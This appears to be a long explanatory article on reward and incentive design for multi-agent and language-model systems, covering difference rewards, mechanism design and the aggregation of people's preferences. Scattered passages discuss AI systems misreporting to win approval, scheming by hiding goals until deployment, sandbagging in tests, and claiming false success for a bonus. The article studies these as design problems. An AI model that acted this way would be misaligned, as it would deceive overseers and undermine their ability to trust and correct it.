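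Two reward signals solve the problem. The part of the brain that controls the song gets more reward for a better song, while the part that decides how to spend time gets more reward for practicing when the song is still poor. The bird can then correct its movements after a bad attempt without being discouraged from trying again. A bird with perfect foresight might not need the second signal, because it would know that practice improves the song later, but real birds, like Liu and colleagues' agents, are more limited.

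The same idea could apply to an AI system that designs solar panels and reports to its overseers. If a reward for better panels also trains the part that decides what to report, the system may learn to say whatever gets its designs approved. The system's developers could instead reward that part only for clear and honest reports.

The main objection is that evolution can balance such signals more safely than engineers can. Evolution acted on millions of birds in an environment that changed slowly. An AI system may enter new situations quickly or even modify itself, so a balance that worked in training may then fail. Parts with different goals might also learn to deceive one another.

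The reply is that a single reward doesn't remove this danger unless it is exactly right. People and monitoring software already oversee AI systems whose goals may differ from theirs, and whether they count as part of the system depends only on where one draws the boundary. Different goals also don't have to cause conflict. Someone can enjoy using a chess program without wanting it to care about anything but chess. The reply is a good answer to the claim that a system needs a single goal to be stable, but it gives designers no method for balancing the rewards. They would still need to test the system and watch how its parts affect one another.

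### Credit among language-model agents

Developers now train teams of language models in which, for example, one model plans, others search for information, and the team gives one answer. Usually only that answer is graded. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) places several of these new training methods in the same line of research as difference rewards. It notes that earlier researchers assumed they would need special access to the environment to learn what would have happened without an agent. Language models interact largely through text, so a developer can often delete one agent's message and run the rest again.

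A developer can't tell from the rewards alone which agents contributed. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Ben-Gal and Tong, 2026) proves that two systems can have the same agents and the same distribution of rewards even though one agent's output affects the expected reward in only one of them. In a simple example, two agents each answer 0 or 1 at random. One system uses agent 1's answer as the reward, and the other uses agent 2's. In both, the reward is 1 half the time, but agent 1 determines it in the first system and has no influence in the second. A developer who records the answers along with the rewards can tell the systems apart.

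Ben-Gal and Tong also study systems in which several models answer the same question and a router picks one answer. Rewarding only the agent whose answer the router picks encourages agents to displace their team-mates. With two agents, agent 1's contribution is the expected grade with both present, minus the grade if only agent 2 were available.

| Correct answers | Average shared reward | Average pay to agent 1 if only the picked agent is paid | Agent 1's contribution |
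|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Only agent 1's | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Only agent 2's | 0.2 | 0 | −0.8 |

When both answers are correct, agent 1 adds nothing but still receives an average reward of 0.8. If the router responds to the quality or style of the answers, agent 1 can gain by learning to draw the router away from an equally good team-mate. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that this kind of training raises each agent's expected reward, but this may not raise the team's score. Shared rewards and rewards based on each agent's contribution both push the agents towards a higher team score on average, so using contributions can improve on shared rewards only by reducing noise.

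Whether rewarding each agent for its own contribution is less noisy than a shared reward depends on how well the developer can estimate the contributions. Ben-Gal and Tong trained small language models on school mathematics problems. With a router that had learned which answers to prefer, exact contributions would have produced about a quarter to a half as much noise as the shared reward. But their main estimate of the contributions, which used only the grades available in training, was 1.9 times as noisy as the shared reward early in training and 15.4 times at the end. The estimate divides by the probability that the router picks each answer, and some of those probabilities became very small.

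With three agents, neither this estimate nor a less noisy alternative did better than the shared reward. With nine agents, the router picked at random, so the probabilities could not become small, and the estimated contributions beat the shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons. At one of the higher learning rates, accuracy collapsed for 4 of the 10 agents trained on the shared reward but for none of those trained on contributions. This fits the finding from the bar that shared rewards get noisier as teams grow. However, the nine agents did not interact, and contributions were not clearly better than rewarding only the picked agent, which is unbiased when the router picks at random.

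*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) tests difference rewards in teams whose members do depend on one another. In its method, SHARP, a planner divides a question into subtasks, and workers search the web or run code. A worker's reward is

0.9 × (1 if the team's answer is correct, otherwise 0) + 0.9 × credit + 0.1 × (quality of its tool use),

where the credit is the grade of the team's answer minus the grade after the developer masks that worker's contribution. The name refers to Shapley values, which average an agent's contribution over every order in which the team could have formed, but SHARP uses only this one comparison to save computation.

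On four sets of difficult questions, SHARP had an average score of 32.56, about 6 per cent higher than the 30.81 of the best rival method, MATPO, which gives the planner and the workers the same reward for a correct answer. The paper's headline improvements are larger, at 23.66 per cent over single agents and 14.05 per cent over teams, because they compare SHARP with the average of several rivals, some of them untrained.

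The effect of the credit is clearest on MuSiQue, the question set the researchers used to train the models. Accuracy was 47.00 per cent without credit, 47.60 with credit for the planner only, 48.00 with credit for the workers only, and 50.76 with both. The MuSiQue test had only 200 questions, so the full gain is seven or eight questions. The share of calls to workers that made the answer worse fell from 5.48 to 4.40 per cent. Training time per batch of questions nearly doubled, from 684 to 1,345 seconds, but the trained team used about 9 per cent less text per question.

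The planner needs a different formula, because the workers would have nothing to do without a planner. SHARP bases the planner's credit on the average of the workers' credits, with negative ones counted as zero. This could favour fragile plans. Suppose one plan always gives the right answer, even if any single worker fails, while another works 60 per cent of the time and needs every worker. If the planner's credit equals the workers' average, and ignoring tool use, the planner receives 0.9 for the reliable plan and 0.6 × (0.9 + 0.9) = 1.08 for the fragile one. The reward would then fail the goal test. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) faces a similar problem with the agent that writes the final answer, because removing that agent leaves nothing to grade. Its method rewards that agent with a mixture of the team's result and the agent's result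 when working alone.

Even a perfectly calculated difference reward is only as good as G. One of SHARP's test questions asks which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781. A worker reported that the governor was Thomas Jefferson and that formal parties did not yet exist, and the team based its answer on that report. When the report was masked, the planner answered "Democratic-Republican". *Who Deserves the Reward?* presents this as an example of a harmful worker, although the worker was right about the history.

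## Can individual payments make self-interested agents serve a common goal?

A landlord can't choose tenants' preferences the way a designer chooses robots' rewards. A and B will still prefer 24 and 18 degrees, but the landlord can charge or pay each of them an amount that depends on what happens. Mechanism design, a branch of economics, studies how to set such rules so that people who pursue their own interests still produce the result the designer wants.

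Assume that money and utility have the same unit, so that one unit of money exactly makes up for one unit of lost utility. Let m_i be the payment agent i receives, which is negative if the agent has to pay. The agent then tries to maximise its total,

u_i(o) + m_i.

In the payment schemes below, the designer's goal is the highest possible sum of the agents' utilities.

### Groves payments

The landlord doesn't know the tenants' utilities and has to ask for them. Suppose the room can be at 18, 21 or 24 degrees, and the landlord picks the temperature with the highest sum of reported utilities. If B tells the truth, A can report ten times its true utilities and get 24 degrees instead of 21.

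In 1973 the economist Theodore Groves described a family of payments that removes this temptation. Each agent i reports a utility function û_i, which may be false. The designer picks the outcome o with the highest reported sum and pays agent i

m_i = Σ_{j≠i} û_j(o) − h_i,

where h_i may depend on the other agents' reports but not on agent i's own. Agent i's total is therefore

u_i(o) + Σ_{j≠i} û_j(o) − h_i.

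Agent i cannot influence h_i, so it does best under the outcome that maximises its own true utility plus the others' reported utilities. If it reports truthfully, the designer maximises that sum. A lie can change the outcome but cannot give agent i a higher total. This is true whatever the others report, so agent i doesn't need to know whether their reports are truthful.

### Clarke payments in the room

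Edward Clarke had proposed the best-known version two years earlier. In his version, h_i is the highest sum the other agents could have reached if the designer had ignored agent i. Each agent then pays for the loss its wishes cause the others.

| Temperature | A's utility | B's utility | Sum | A pays | A's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | −36 | 0 | −36 | 0 | −36 |
| 21 | −9 | −9 | −18 | 9 | −18 |
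| 24 | 0 | −36 | −36 | 36 | −36 |

If both tenants tell the truth, the landlord chooses 21 degrees. Without A, the landlord would have chosen 18 degrees, and B's utility would have been 0 instead of −9. A's presence lowers B's utility by 9, so A pays 9. B pays 9 for the same reason. If A reports ten times its true utilities, the reported sums for 18, 21 and 24 degrees are −360, −99 and −36, and the landlord chooses 24 degrees. A's utility from the temperature is then 0, but it pays 36, so its total is −36 instead of the −18 it would get by telling the truth.

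In every row, A's total and B's total both equal the sum of their utilities. The payments therefore give A and B the same number to maximise, although A still prefers 24 degrees and B still prefers 18. The landlord has to bill them differently to achieve this. At 24 degrees, for example, A pays 36 and B pays nothing.

Clarke payments resemble difference rewards, which equal the value of the designer's goal minus the value it would have had without one agent's action. Garrido-Merchán's dictionary of game theory and reinforcement learning pairs the two ideas. If everyone reports truthfully, A's utility after the payment is the sum of everyone's utilities minus the highest sum the others could have had without A. But a difference reward usually keeps the other agents' actions fixed, while Clarke's calculation assumes the landlord would choose again for B, setting the room to 18 degrees instead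 of 21.

Unlike a difference reward, a payment must also leave out the agent's own utility. A robot has no comfort of its own, so its reward has to contain the whole goal, but a tenant already feels the temperature. If the landlord paid A the sum of both utilities, A would count its own comfort twice. It would then aim for 22 degrees instead of 21 if the room could be at any temperature.

### Payments that do not balance

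In this example the landlord collects 18 from the tenants. If they had fought over the temperature with their own units, the room would have stayed at 20 degrees, with utilities of −16 for A and −4 for B. Before payments, the scheme raises the sum of their utilities from −20 to −18. After paying, each tenant's utility is −18, so both are worse off than without the scheme unless they get enough of the money back.

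If the landlord refunds the takings in equal shares, the tenants no longer have an incentive to report truthfully. When both are truthful, A gets 9 back and ends at −9. But A can instead report utilities of −36, −26 and 0. The reported sums become −36, −35 and −36, so the landlord still chooses 21 degrees. B's bill rises from 9 to 26, because A now appears to suffer more from losing its favourite temperature. The takings are 35, so A gets 17.5 back and ends at −0.5. The landlord could safely promise a fixed refund of 9 each, but only by knowing the takings in advance.

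Green and Laffont proved in the 1970s that if agents may have any utilities, no scheme can always meet three conditions at once: choose the outcome with the highest total utility, make truthful reporting best for each agent whatever the others report, and have payments that add up to zero. They also showed that only Groves payments meet the first two conditions.

The two-agent case shows why Groves payments can't always balance. Let W be the highest sum of reported utilities. The payments to A and B add up to W − h_A − h_B, so they balance only if W = h_A + h_B for every pair of reports. Here h_A depends only on B's report and h_B only on A's. Suppose each tenant either has the utilities given above or doesn't care about the temperature and reports 0 for every option.

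| Value of W | B prefers 18 degrees | B doesn't care |
|---|---|---|
| A prefers 24 degrees | −18 | 0 |
| A doesn't care | 0 | 0 |

The payments cannot balance in all four cases. If they did, the two cases on each diagonal would add up to the same sum, because each diagonal contains h_A once for each of B's reports and h_B once for each of A's. But one diagonal adds up to −18 and the other to 0.

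Agents can also defeat the scheme by agreeing on what to report. Telling the truth is best for each tenant acting alone, but the two can do better by lying together. If both claim that 21 degrees is by far their favourite temperature, neither seems to make the other worse off, so neither pays, and each ends at −9 instead of −18.

### Teams that divide what they produce

A designer may know what everyone wants but not be able to see how hard they work. In 1982 Bengt Holmström showed that people who simply split what they produce together put in too little effort.

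In a simple example, two agents choose efforts e_1 and e_2. Their output is e_1 + e_2, and effort costs each agent e_i²/2. Each extra unit of effort adds 1 to output and has a marginal cost of e_i, so the pair does best when each agent chooses an effort of 1. Output is then 2 and total cost is 1, which leaves a surplus of 1. If they split the output equally, each agent receives only half of what its effort adds, so it maximises e_i/2 − e_i²/2 and chooses an effort of 1/2. Output falls to 1 and total cost to 1/4, which leaves a surplus of 3/4. With n agents and equal shares, each would choose an effort of 1/n.

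Other ways of dividing the output have the same problem. For both agents to choose an effort of 1, each must receive the full value of an extra unit of output. Together they would have to receive 2 for every extra unit, but there is only 1 to share.

An outsider can solve this because the agents' payments then no longer have to add up to the output. Suppose the outsider takes the output, pays each agent an amount equal to the whole of it, and charges each a fixed fee of 1. Each agent now maximises e_i − e_i²/2 and chooses an effort of 1. At an output of 2, each receives 2 − 1 = 1, so the outsider neither gains nor loses. But if output falls to 1.5, the agents receive 0.5 each and the outsider keeps the remaining 0.5. The outsider therefore profits when the team falls short, which would give it a reason to supply the team with bad tools.

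### Money and training rewards

Balance matters for money because somebody has to supply every payment, whereas nobody gives anything up when a training reward rises. A designer can credit each of two robots with their team's full output, even though the team produced it only once. The sum of their rewards doesn't matter in practice, so neither Green and Laffont's result nor Holmström's prevents the designer from giving every robot the incentive to serve the goal.

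This freedom depends on one designer controlling all the rewards. If A's and B's heating programs belong to different people, neither owner has a reason to accept a new reward just because it would improve the total. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) similarly criticize research that adds cooperative motives to an agent's reward. They argue that such work often doesn't explain where the extra reward comes from, and that a self-interested agent may have no reason to adopt it.

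Computing credits fall between money and training rewards. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) considers personal AI agents that earn a larger budget for future computation when they do well. Granting the credit costs the owner nothing until the agent spends it. If the bonuses are money, Su counts them as costs as soon as the owner pays them.

### Passing on part of a reward

Agents can also change each other's incentives without outside money by agreeing in advance to share what they earn. Suppose both players in the earlier prisoner's dilemma pass a share s of their reward to the other. Each then counts the other's payoff s/(1 − s) times as heavily as its own. Cooperating becomes the better choice when this weight exceeds 2/3 against a cooperator or 1/4 against a defector, which means passing on more than 40 or 20 per cent respectively. At exactly 40 per cent, the rewards are as follows.

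| A's action | B's action | A's reward after sharing | B's reward after sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | 3 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 2 | 3 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 3 | 2 |
| Defect | Defect | 1 | 1 |

Against a cooperator, A is now indifferent between cooperating and defecting. If the players pass on a slightly larger share, cooperation becomes strictly dominant, meaning it is better whatever the other player does. The total in each row is the same as in the original game, so the payments balance. Passing on 50 per cent would give the players identical rewards, but they can keep a little more than half and still have good reason to cooperate.

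Willis and colleagues looked for the smallest transfers that make cooperation dominant in games where cooperating always raises the group's total. They first let every player keep the same share of its reward and divide the rest equally among the others. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, a lone defector gets 4 instead of the usual 5, so each player can keep 75 per cent of its reward.

Willis and colleagues then let each player choose which players receive shares of its reward. With n players, this gives a table of n² shares. They used linear programming, a method for optimising under linear constraints, to maximise the share kept by the player who keeps least. One constraint for each player and each combination of the others' choices ensures that no player gains by defecting.

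How much tailoring the transfers helps depends on who affects whom. Suppose each of n players can gain 1 by defecting or give others a benefit of 3 by cooperating.

| Who receives the benefit of 3 | Share each of 10 players can keep with equal transfers | Share with tailored transfers |
|---|---|---|
| The next player in a ring | 25% | 75% |
| All the other players equally | 25% | 25% |

In the ring, each player only needs to pay the one player whose cooperation benefits it. If it pays everyone equally, most of the payment goes to players who can't benefit it. When the benefit of cooperation is spread over everyone, each player gains too little to offer much in return, and players in large groups have to give up nearly all their rewards. With 100 players, they could keep only about 3 per cent.

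Tailored transfers can also assign different roles. In another of the paper's games, the three players do best when exactly two of them cooperate. Because the game is symmetrical, only unequal transfers can determine which player should not cooperate, and the players must agree on that person beforehand. Under these transfers, some players keep as little as 3/11 of their reward.

The method needs binding agreements, rational players and a currency that everyone values equally. It also becomes slow for large groups, because the number of constraints roughly doubles with each new player. In one test, a laptop took 0.02 seconds for 8 players and 86 seconds for 17.

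Even a player who understands the agreement may refuse to sign it. In a game of chicken, a lone defector gets 4 and two cooperators get 3 each, so a player who expects the other to give way has no reason to share rewards. The agreement may also be unfair. In a prisoner's dilemma where one player's rewards are three times the other's, mutual cooperation gives them 9 and 3 before any sharing, but the player with the larger rewards may have to give away so much that both end up with 6. Willis and colleagues also note that successful cooperation may harm outsiders, for example when firms collude.

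### Agents that learn what to pay

Agents in a long game cannot easily specify every useful payment in advance. In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2020) let agents learn payments while they play. Each agent has an ordinary policy for acting and a separate neural network that sets how much reward to give the other agents for their actions.

Simply adding "give a reward" to an agent's list of actions works badly. The recipient may change its behaviour only after many rounds of learning, whereas an ordinary learning program looks for the benefits of an action within the current round. Yang and colleagues therefore calculate how a payment changes the recipient's next policy, and how that new policy changes the payer's own return:

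effect of i's payments on J_i = Σ_{j≠i} (change in j's policy per unit of payment) × (change in J_i per unit of change in j's policy).

The agents play a round, adjust their policies using the rewards and payments, and play again. Each payer then adjusts its payments based on the second round, with a penalty for the amount it has given away.

In a small test called Escape Room, one of two agents must pull a lever and lose 1 point of reward so that the other can leave through a door and receive 10. Without payments, independent learners either stayed where they were or both went for the door. Agents with learned payments came close to the best total of 9, and in a version with three agents they came close to the best total of 8. Ordinary learners that could give a reward as an extra action succeeded in some of the 20 runs and failed in others.

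Yang and colleagues also tested the method in Cleanup, a game in which apples grow only if somebody cleans a river. One agent learned to clean while the other collected nearly all the apples and paid the cleaner. Over five runs on each of two maps, the agents did much better than independent learners and approached the score of a central program that maximised their joint reward.

These payments gave the recipient's policy extra reward but took none from the payer's policy, so they were not transfers in the sense used by Willis and colleagues. Only the network that set the payments was penalized for them. The experiment therefore shows that learning programs can discover useful incentives, but not that agents could fund those incentives from their own rewards.

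Learning what to pay also does not ensure that both sides benefit equally. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two agents that learned what to pay each other came to cooperate. When Yang and colleagues paired one such agent with an ordinary learner, the paying agent defected while its payments induced the other to cooperate. Agents in these experiments cannot refuse a payment, and the researchers leave open how to prevent this kind of exploitation.

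The payments can also become less accurate once every agent behaves well. Yang and colleagues tested the apple collector's payments on a scripted partner and found that, at several points in training, the collector paid more for successful cleaning than for attempts that missed the dirt. After 40,000 rounds it was paying for misses too, perhaps because its real partner no longer missed, so training no longer showed it the difference.

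### One leader who pays several followers

A designer who knows how the agents will respond can calculate payments for each of them. Wei, Han and Fu (2026), in *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems*, treat this as two nested optimisation problems. In the inner problem, each agent chooses the policy that maximises its own reward plus its payment. In the outer problem, the designer chooses payments that maximise the value it gets from the agents' behaviour, minus a weighted cost of paying them.

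One of their examples has two followers. The first will change its destination for a payment of 1 and the second for a payment of 2. The leader receives 5 if one of them changes and 6 if both do.

| Follower paid | Cost | Leader's gain after the payment |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Only the first | 1 | 4 |
| Only the second | 2 | 3 |
| Both | 3 | 3 |

The leader should pay only the first follower, although the two followers together would produce the most. This solution is hard to find by small adjustments. If neither follower is paid, a payment of 0.1 costs money without changing anyone's behaviour, so a program that looks for gradual improvements stays where it started. Such a search can stop at any of the four rows of the table.

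The same difficulty appeared in a simulation with two robots on a six-by-six grid. The robots preferred one destination, and the leader wanted them to go to others. Wei and colleagues began with payments of 2 to each robot and tried three starting policies. The leader's final score, after subtracting the weighted cost, was 0.07, 1.75 or 8.94, depending on the starting policies. The highest score came from starting with policies that already served the leader as well as possible. They proved that the method settles at a point where small changes bring no improvement, but the payments at that point may be far from the best.

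Wei and colleagues also assume that the leader knows each follower's rewards, that followers break ties in the leader's favour, and that no follower's action affects another follower's situation. The last assumption fails in A and B's room, because each changes the temperature for both.

### Supervisors and AI workers

Many AI systems now have a supervising language model that gives tasks to other models and combines their answers. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) argues that designers should study these systems with the economics of delegation. A worker model may have seen documents that the supervisor has not, and its explanation may leave out much of how it reached an answer. The supervisor could ask to see everything, but reading it all might take as much work as doing the task.

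Economists call it adverse selection when a supervisor can't tell what kind of worker it is dealing with before assigning a task, and moral hazard when it can't see what the worker does afterwards. Rauba and colleagues apply both terms to scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues a goal of its own. They class a model that hides its aims until developers deploy it as adverse selection, and one that secretly works against its instructions as moral hazard.

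One paper illustrates the remedy for hidden effort with a gold miner, who makes a find worth either 2,000 or 500. The chance of the larger find is two thirds if the miner works hard and one third otherwise. A fixed wage gives the miner no reason to work hard. If hard work costs the miner c, a bonus for the larger find must be at least 3c, because hard work raises the chance of earning it from one third to two thirds. In the paper's example, a bonus of 100 increases the employer's expected profit from 1,000 to about 1,433.

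The comparison gives designers useful tools, but it does not show that AI models respond to bonuses as miners do. Rauba and colleagues answer the objection that language models may not be rational by saying that developers train them to optimise objectives. But a model trained to score well will not necessarily try to collect further rewards in use. The paper also requires payments to add up to zero or less. This rule is sensible for money, but a developer who only sets training rewards can ignore it.

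Delegation becomes harder when an agent reports something, learns more, and then acts in private. Tian (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, analyses ongoing relationships of this kind. An agent may combine a false report with whichever later action makes the lie most profitable. A payment that rewards honest reports from obedient agents may therefore fail, and the designer has to check both choices together. For example, a capable system might pretend to be weak in a test and later use the skills it concealed. Pretending to be capable is often harder, because a weak system cannot always demonstrate skills it lacks.

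Besides using payments, the designer in Tian's model can restrict an agent's access to tools or make its future permissions depend on its present behaviour. In one version of the model, the distortion caused by the agent's initial private information fades over time, but a second distortion remains whenever the available incentives are too weak to control hidden actions. Tian takes this as a reason to grant autonomy in stages, though the best level of autonomy need not rise at every stage.

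### Payments that change nothing

A number in an account is an incentive only if it affects the agent's decision. Su states that if two payment schemes leave an agent with the same possible actions, payoffs and beliefs, its best action is the same under both. A payment can therefore work only by changing what the agent can do, what it gets or what it believes.

This matters for language models because a developer can easily write a payment into a prompt without connecting it to anything. The sentence "You will earn a bonus for a good answer" may change what the model believes, or only how it reacts to the text. If no bonus exists and the developer does not use the promised score in training, the model's payoffs stay the same. A budget the agent cannot spend does not change its payoffs either.

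Su adds that the payment must depend on a result somebody has checked. If an agent receives a bonus whenever it claims success, it earns as much from a false claim as from a true one. The bonus then gives it a reason to claim success every time, but not to work harder.

Su compared prompts that described incentives with a policy that gave the models more resources for some tasks, using 240 runs with two language models and 60 tasks. The prompts had no detectable effect on success. The policy raised success on the hardest group of tasks from 60 to 100 per cent, at 4.8 times the cost. The results support the advice not to rely on promises in a prompt, although a test of this size could miss a small effect. They are weaker evidence that the models responded to an incentive, because more computation can improve a model's answers even if the model is not trying to earn it.

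## What should a shared reward measure when an outcome helps some and harms others?

If a landlord sends the same reward to both heating programs in A and B's room, that reward can't rank temperatures as both tenants do, so the landlord needs a rule for weighing A's discomfort against B's. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that, under a few conditions, every such rule is a weighted sum of the tenants' utilities.

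### Harsanyi's theorem

Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, sets out the conditions.

- Each person's preferences over gambles meet the conditions of von Neumann and Morgenstern, so a utility function u_i represents them.
- The group's preferences meet the same conditions, so a function U represents them.
- If every person is indifferent between two gambles, the group is indifferent too.
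- Everyone assigns the same probabilities to events.

It follows that

U(o) = c + Σ_i w_i · u_i(o),

with the same constant c and the same weights w_i for every outcome.

The third condition implies that the group's value for a gamble depends only on the list of people's expected utilities. If a gamble gives outcome o with probability p and o′ otherwise, each person's expected utility is p·u_i(o) + (1 − p)·u_i(o′), and the group's value is p·U(o) + (1 − p)·U(o′). Averaging two lists of utilities therefore averages the group's values in the same proportions, and only a weighted sum of the utilities plus a constant has this property.

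The theorem does not determine the weights, and some may be negative. Pitis accepts negative weights because the group may want the opposite of what a sociopath wants when everybody else is indifferent. Making every weight positive requires a stronger condition: the group must prefer one gamble to another whenever at least one person strictly prefers it and nobody prefers the other.

The condition about probabilities also matters. Suppose the landlord offers to set the room to 24 degrees if tomorrow is cold and to 18 if it is mild. A is 90 per cent sure of cold weather, and B is 90 per cent sure of mild weather. Each expects to lose 3.6, so both prefer the offer to 21 degrees, where each loses 9. But whatever the weather, one of them will lose 36, twice their combined loss at 21 degrees. A landlord who respects their unanimous choice can't also maximise the sum of their utilities. Pitis suggests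 judging everyone's prospects by one set of probabilities, such as those of the agent that combines the preferences, although this overrides the tenants' own beliefs.

### The room's best compromise

With weights w_A and w_B, the weighted sum is highest at

x* = (24·w_A + 18·w_B) / (w_A + w_B).

| Weight on A : weight on B | Best temperature | A's loss | B's loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
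| 1 : 0 | 24 | 0 | 36 | 36 |
| 3 : 1 | 22.5 | 2.25 | 20.25 | 22.5 |
| 1 : 1 | 21 | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| 1 : 3 | 19.5 | 20.25 | 2.25 | 22.5 |
| 0 : 1 | 18 | 36 | 0 | 36 |

With equal weights, the sum of the utilities is

u_A + u_B = −2(x − 21)² − 18.

The programs can bring the first term to zero by keeping the room at 21 degrees, but the loss of 18 remains at every temperature. Between 18 and 24 degrees, the distances to the two favourite temperatures always add up to 6 degrees, so the landlord can only move discomfort from one tenant to the other, and the weights determine how much each tenant bears.

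The reward may not show this loss. If the landlord uses the compromise reward −(x − 21)², the programs receive the highest possible reward, 0, at 21 degrees, even though A and B are each 3 degrees from a comfortable temperature.

### Utilities without a common scale

Equal weights mean little unless one unit of A's utility is worth as much as one unit of B's. If A doubles its utility numbers, its preferences stay the same, but the sum is now highest at 22 degrees instead of 21. In the original units, A's loss falls from 9 to 4 and B's rises from 9 to 16. If A multiplies its utility by k, the room is set to 24 − 6/(k + 1) degrees, so A can bring it as close to 24 as it likes by choosing a large enough k. Groves payments can remove the incentive to exaggerate, but they use money as the common scale.

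*Balancing Multiple Sources of Reward in Reinforcement Learning* (Shelton, 2000) discusses a home entertainment system that chooses television programmes. Each resident has a dial for rewarding it. Shelton argues that a resident who gives rewards twice as large as another's should not get twice the control, so his method never adds the rewards together. Instead, every resident in the room has the same total number of votes, which the system spreads over situations and actions on that resident's behalf. It looks for a Nash equilibrium between the residents' votes.

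In one of Shelton's tests, an agent repeatedly came to a junction between two loops. One user rewarded it for passing a point on the left loop, and the other for passing a point on the right loop. An agent that maximised the summed reward could have gone round the same loop for ever, because both loops gave the same total reward. With the voting method, both users' votes went mostly to the junction, where they disagreed, and the agent picked a loop at random each time. If one user left, the agent switched to the other's preferred policy without further training.

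Shelton writes that no user could gain by lying about its rewards, since the system already votes in each user's interest. This is true if the other votes stay fixed, but a false report may also change the votes the system casts for everyone else. Another problem with equal votes is that a resident who slightly prefers a warm room has as much say as one who gets ill from the cold.

Designers can also rescale each person's utility to run from 0 to 1. Over the room's full range, from 12 to 28 degrees, A's utility varies by 144 and B's by 100, so the rescaled sum is highest at about 20.5 degrees. If the room can reach only 18 to 24 degrees, both utilities vary by 36 and the sum is highest at 21. The compromise therefore depends on temperatures that neither tenant would choose. None of these methods can determine the right weights. Somebody has to judge how much each person's gains and losses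 matter, and the weights in the theorem express that judgement precisely.

### Losses that fall on one person

Even with a common scale, minimising the summed loss may place a heavy loss on one person. Suppose nine tenants prefer 24 degrees, one prefers 18, and each tenant's loss is the square of the difference from their preferred temperature. With equal weights, the best temperature is 23.4 degrees, where the nine lose 0.36 each and the tenth loses 29.16. At 21 degrees the tenth tenant would lose 20.16 less, but the others would lose 8.64 more each, or 77.76 altogether. A defender of the sum can say that ignoring the 77.76 would count nine people for less than one. An opponent can reply that one person feels the whole loss of 29.16, while the 77.76 is spread over nine people.

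The worst-off rule instead ranks options by the lowest utility anyone gets. For these ten tenants, it picks 21 degrees. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that no single Markov reward can rank policies by the lowest expected return, unless the same party's return is always the lowest. More generally, it shows that a single Markov reward can express a rule for combining several rewards only if the rule is equivalent to a weighted sum.

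For example, suppose a program controls the room temperature for tenants A and B and can choose only 18 or 24 degrees. Always choosing 18 leaves A with a utility of −36, and always choosing 24 leaves B with −36, so the two policies tie under the worst-off rule. Tossing a coin gives both tenants an expected utility of −18, which is better under that rule than either fixed choice. But the expected reward of the toss is the average of the rewards for 18 and 24 degrees, so it can't be higher than both.

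The worst-off rule breaks one of Harsanyi's conditions here. A group that meets the conditions of von Neumann and Morgenstern must consider a coin toss between two equally good options exactly as good as either option. Anyone who thinks tossing a coin is fairer than always favouring A will doubt that a group should meet these conditions. A defender of the sum can reply that once the coin has landed, one tenant is just as uncomfortable as before.

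A designer can still reward the lowest utility at each moment, min(u_A(x), u_B(x)), but this ignores how each tenant fares over time. If the room alternates daily between 18 and 24 degrees, the reward is −36 every day, although each tenant averages −18. A constant 18.5 degrees gets a higher reward, −30.25, even though A's utility is then −30.25 every day. To compare the tenants' totals, the reward would have to depend on each tenant's utility so far.

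Skalse and Abate require the reward to rank all policies correctly, because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the order of the others matters too. A less demanding test requires only that one particular policy come out best. If that policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state, a suitable Markov reward always exists.

The worst-off rule also requires more information about the utilities than the sum does. A designer must be able to say who is worse off, as well as who gains more from a change. For example, adding 20 to A's utility at every temperature changes none of A's preferences, and the sum is still highest at 21 degrees. But A now looks better off than B at 21 degrees, so the worst-off rule moves the room to about 19.3 degrees.

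### Parties with different patience

A weighted sum can also fail as a reward when the parties discount the future at different rates. In Pitis's example, an agent chooses between work and play at every step. Play gives a reward of 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, so its value fades quickly with delay. Work gives 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9.

| Plan | Value from play | Value from work | Sum |
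|---|---|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The agent plays today and plans to work from tomorrow. But tomorrow the plans have the same values as today, so it plays again. By putting off work every day, it ends up with the worst plan in the table.

Pitis proves that no rule can avoid this in general if it meets Harsanyi's conditions, depends only on the present state, and lets each party's preferences count. He also requires dynamic consistency, which means the agent must still want tomorrow what it plans today. When one party is indifferent between two future plans, the other party's preference decides, so the group must discount as that party does. The same argument applies with the parties swapped, so the group's discount factor would have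 to equal both of theirs, which is impossible if they differ. A household robot that serves a couple who differ in patience faces the same problem.

The solution is to let the weights depend on the past. At the end of each step, the agent multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor. After one step of play, the weights are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Playing again before working is then worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.68, and working immediately is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, so the agent works as planned. It only has to remember one extra number for each objective.

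This remedy increasingly favours the patient party. After ten steps, the weight on play is about 0.001 and the weight on work about 0.35. If the two objectives belong to two people, the impatient one soon has almost no influence. Pitis notes that strict consistency makes the preferences of the first moment override all later ones, and suggests gradually forgetting the past by mixing the original weights back in at every step. In one example, the agent's preferences shift towards occasional play. With strict consistency, it plays once and then works for ever, but with a little forgetting, it works for 14 steps after playing and then plays every tenth step. Forgetting lowers the plan's value by about 3 per cent, judged by the standards of the first step.

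### Adding other agents' prospects to the reward

Many agents have a task of their own and affect other people only as a side effect. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, train such an agent to care about whoever uses the environment after it. The agent learns alone, while the others have fixed policies and act once it has finished. Its reward at each step is α_1·r_1, where r_1 is the reward for its own task. On reaching its final state s′, it also receives

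γ · α_2 · Σ_V P(V) · V(s′).

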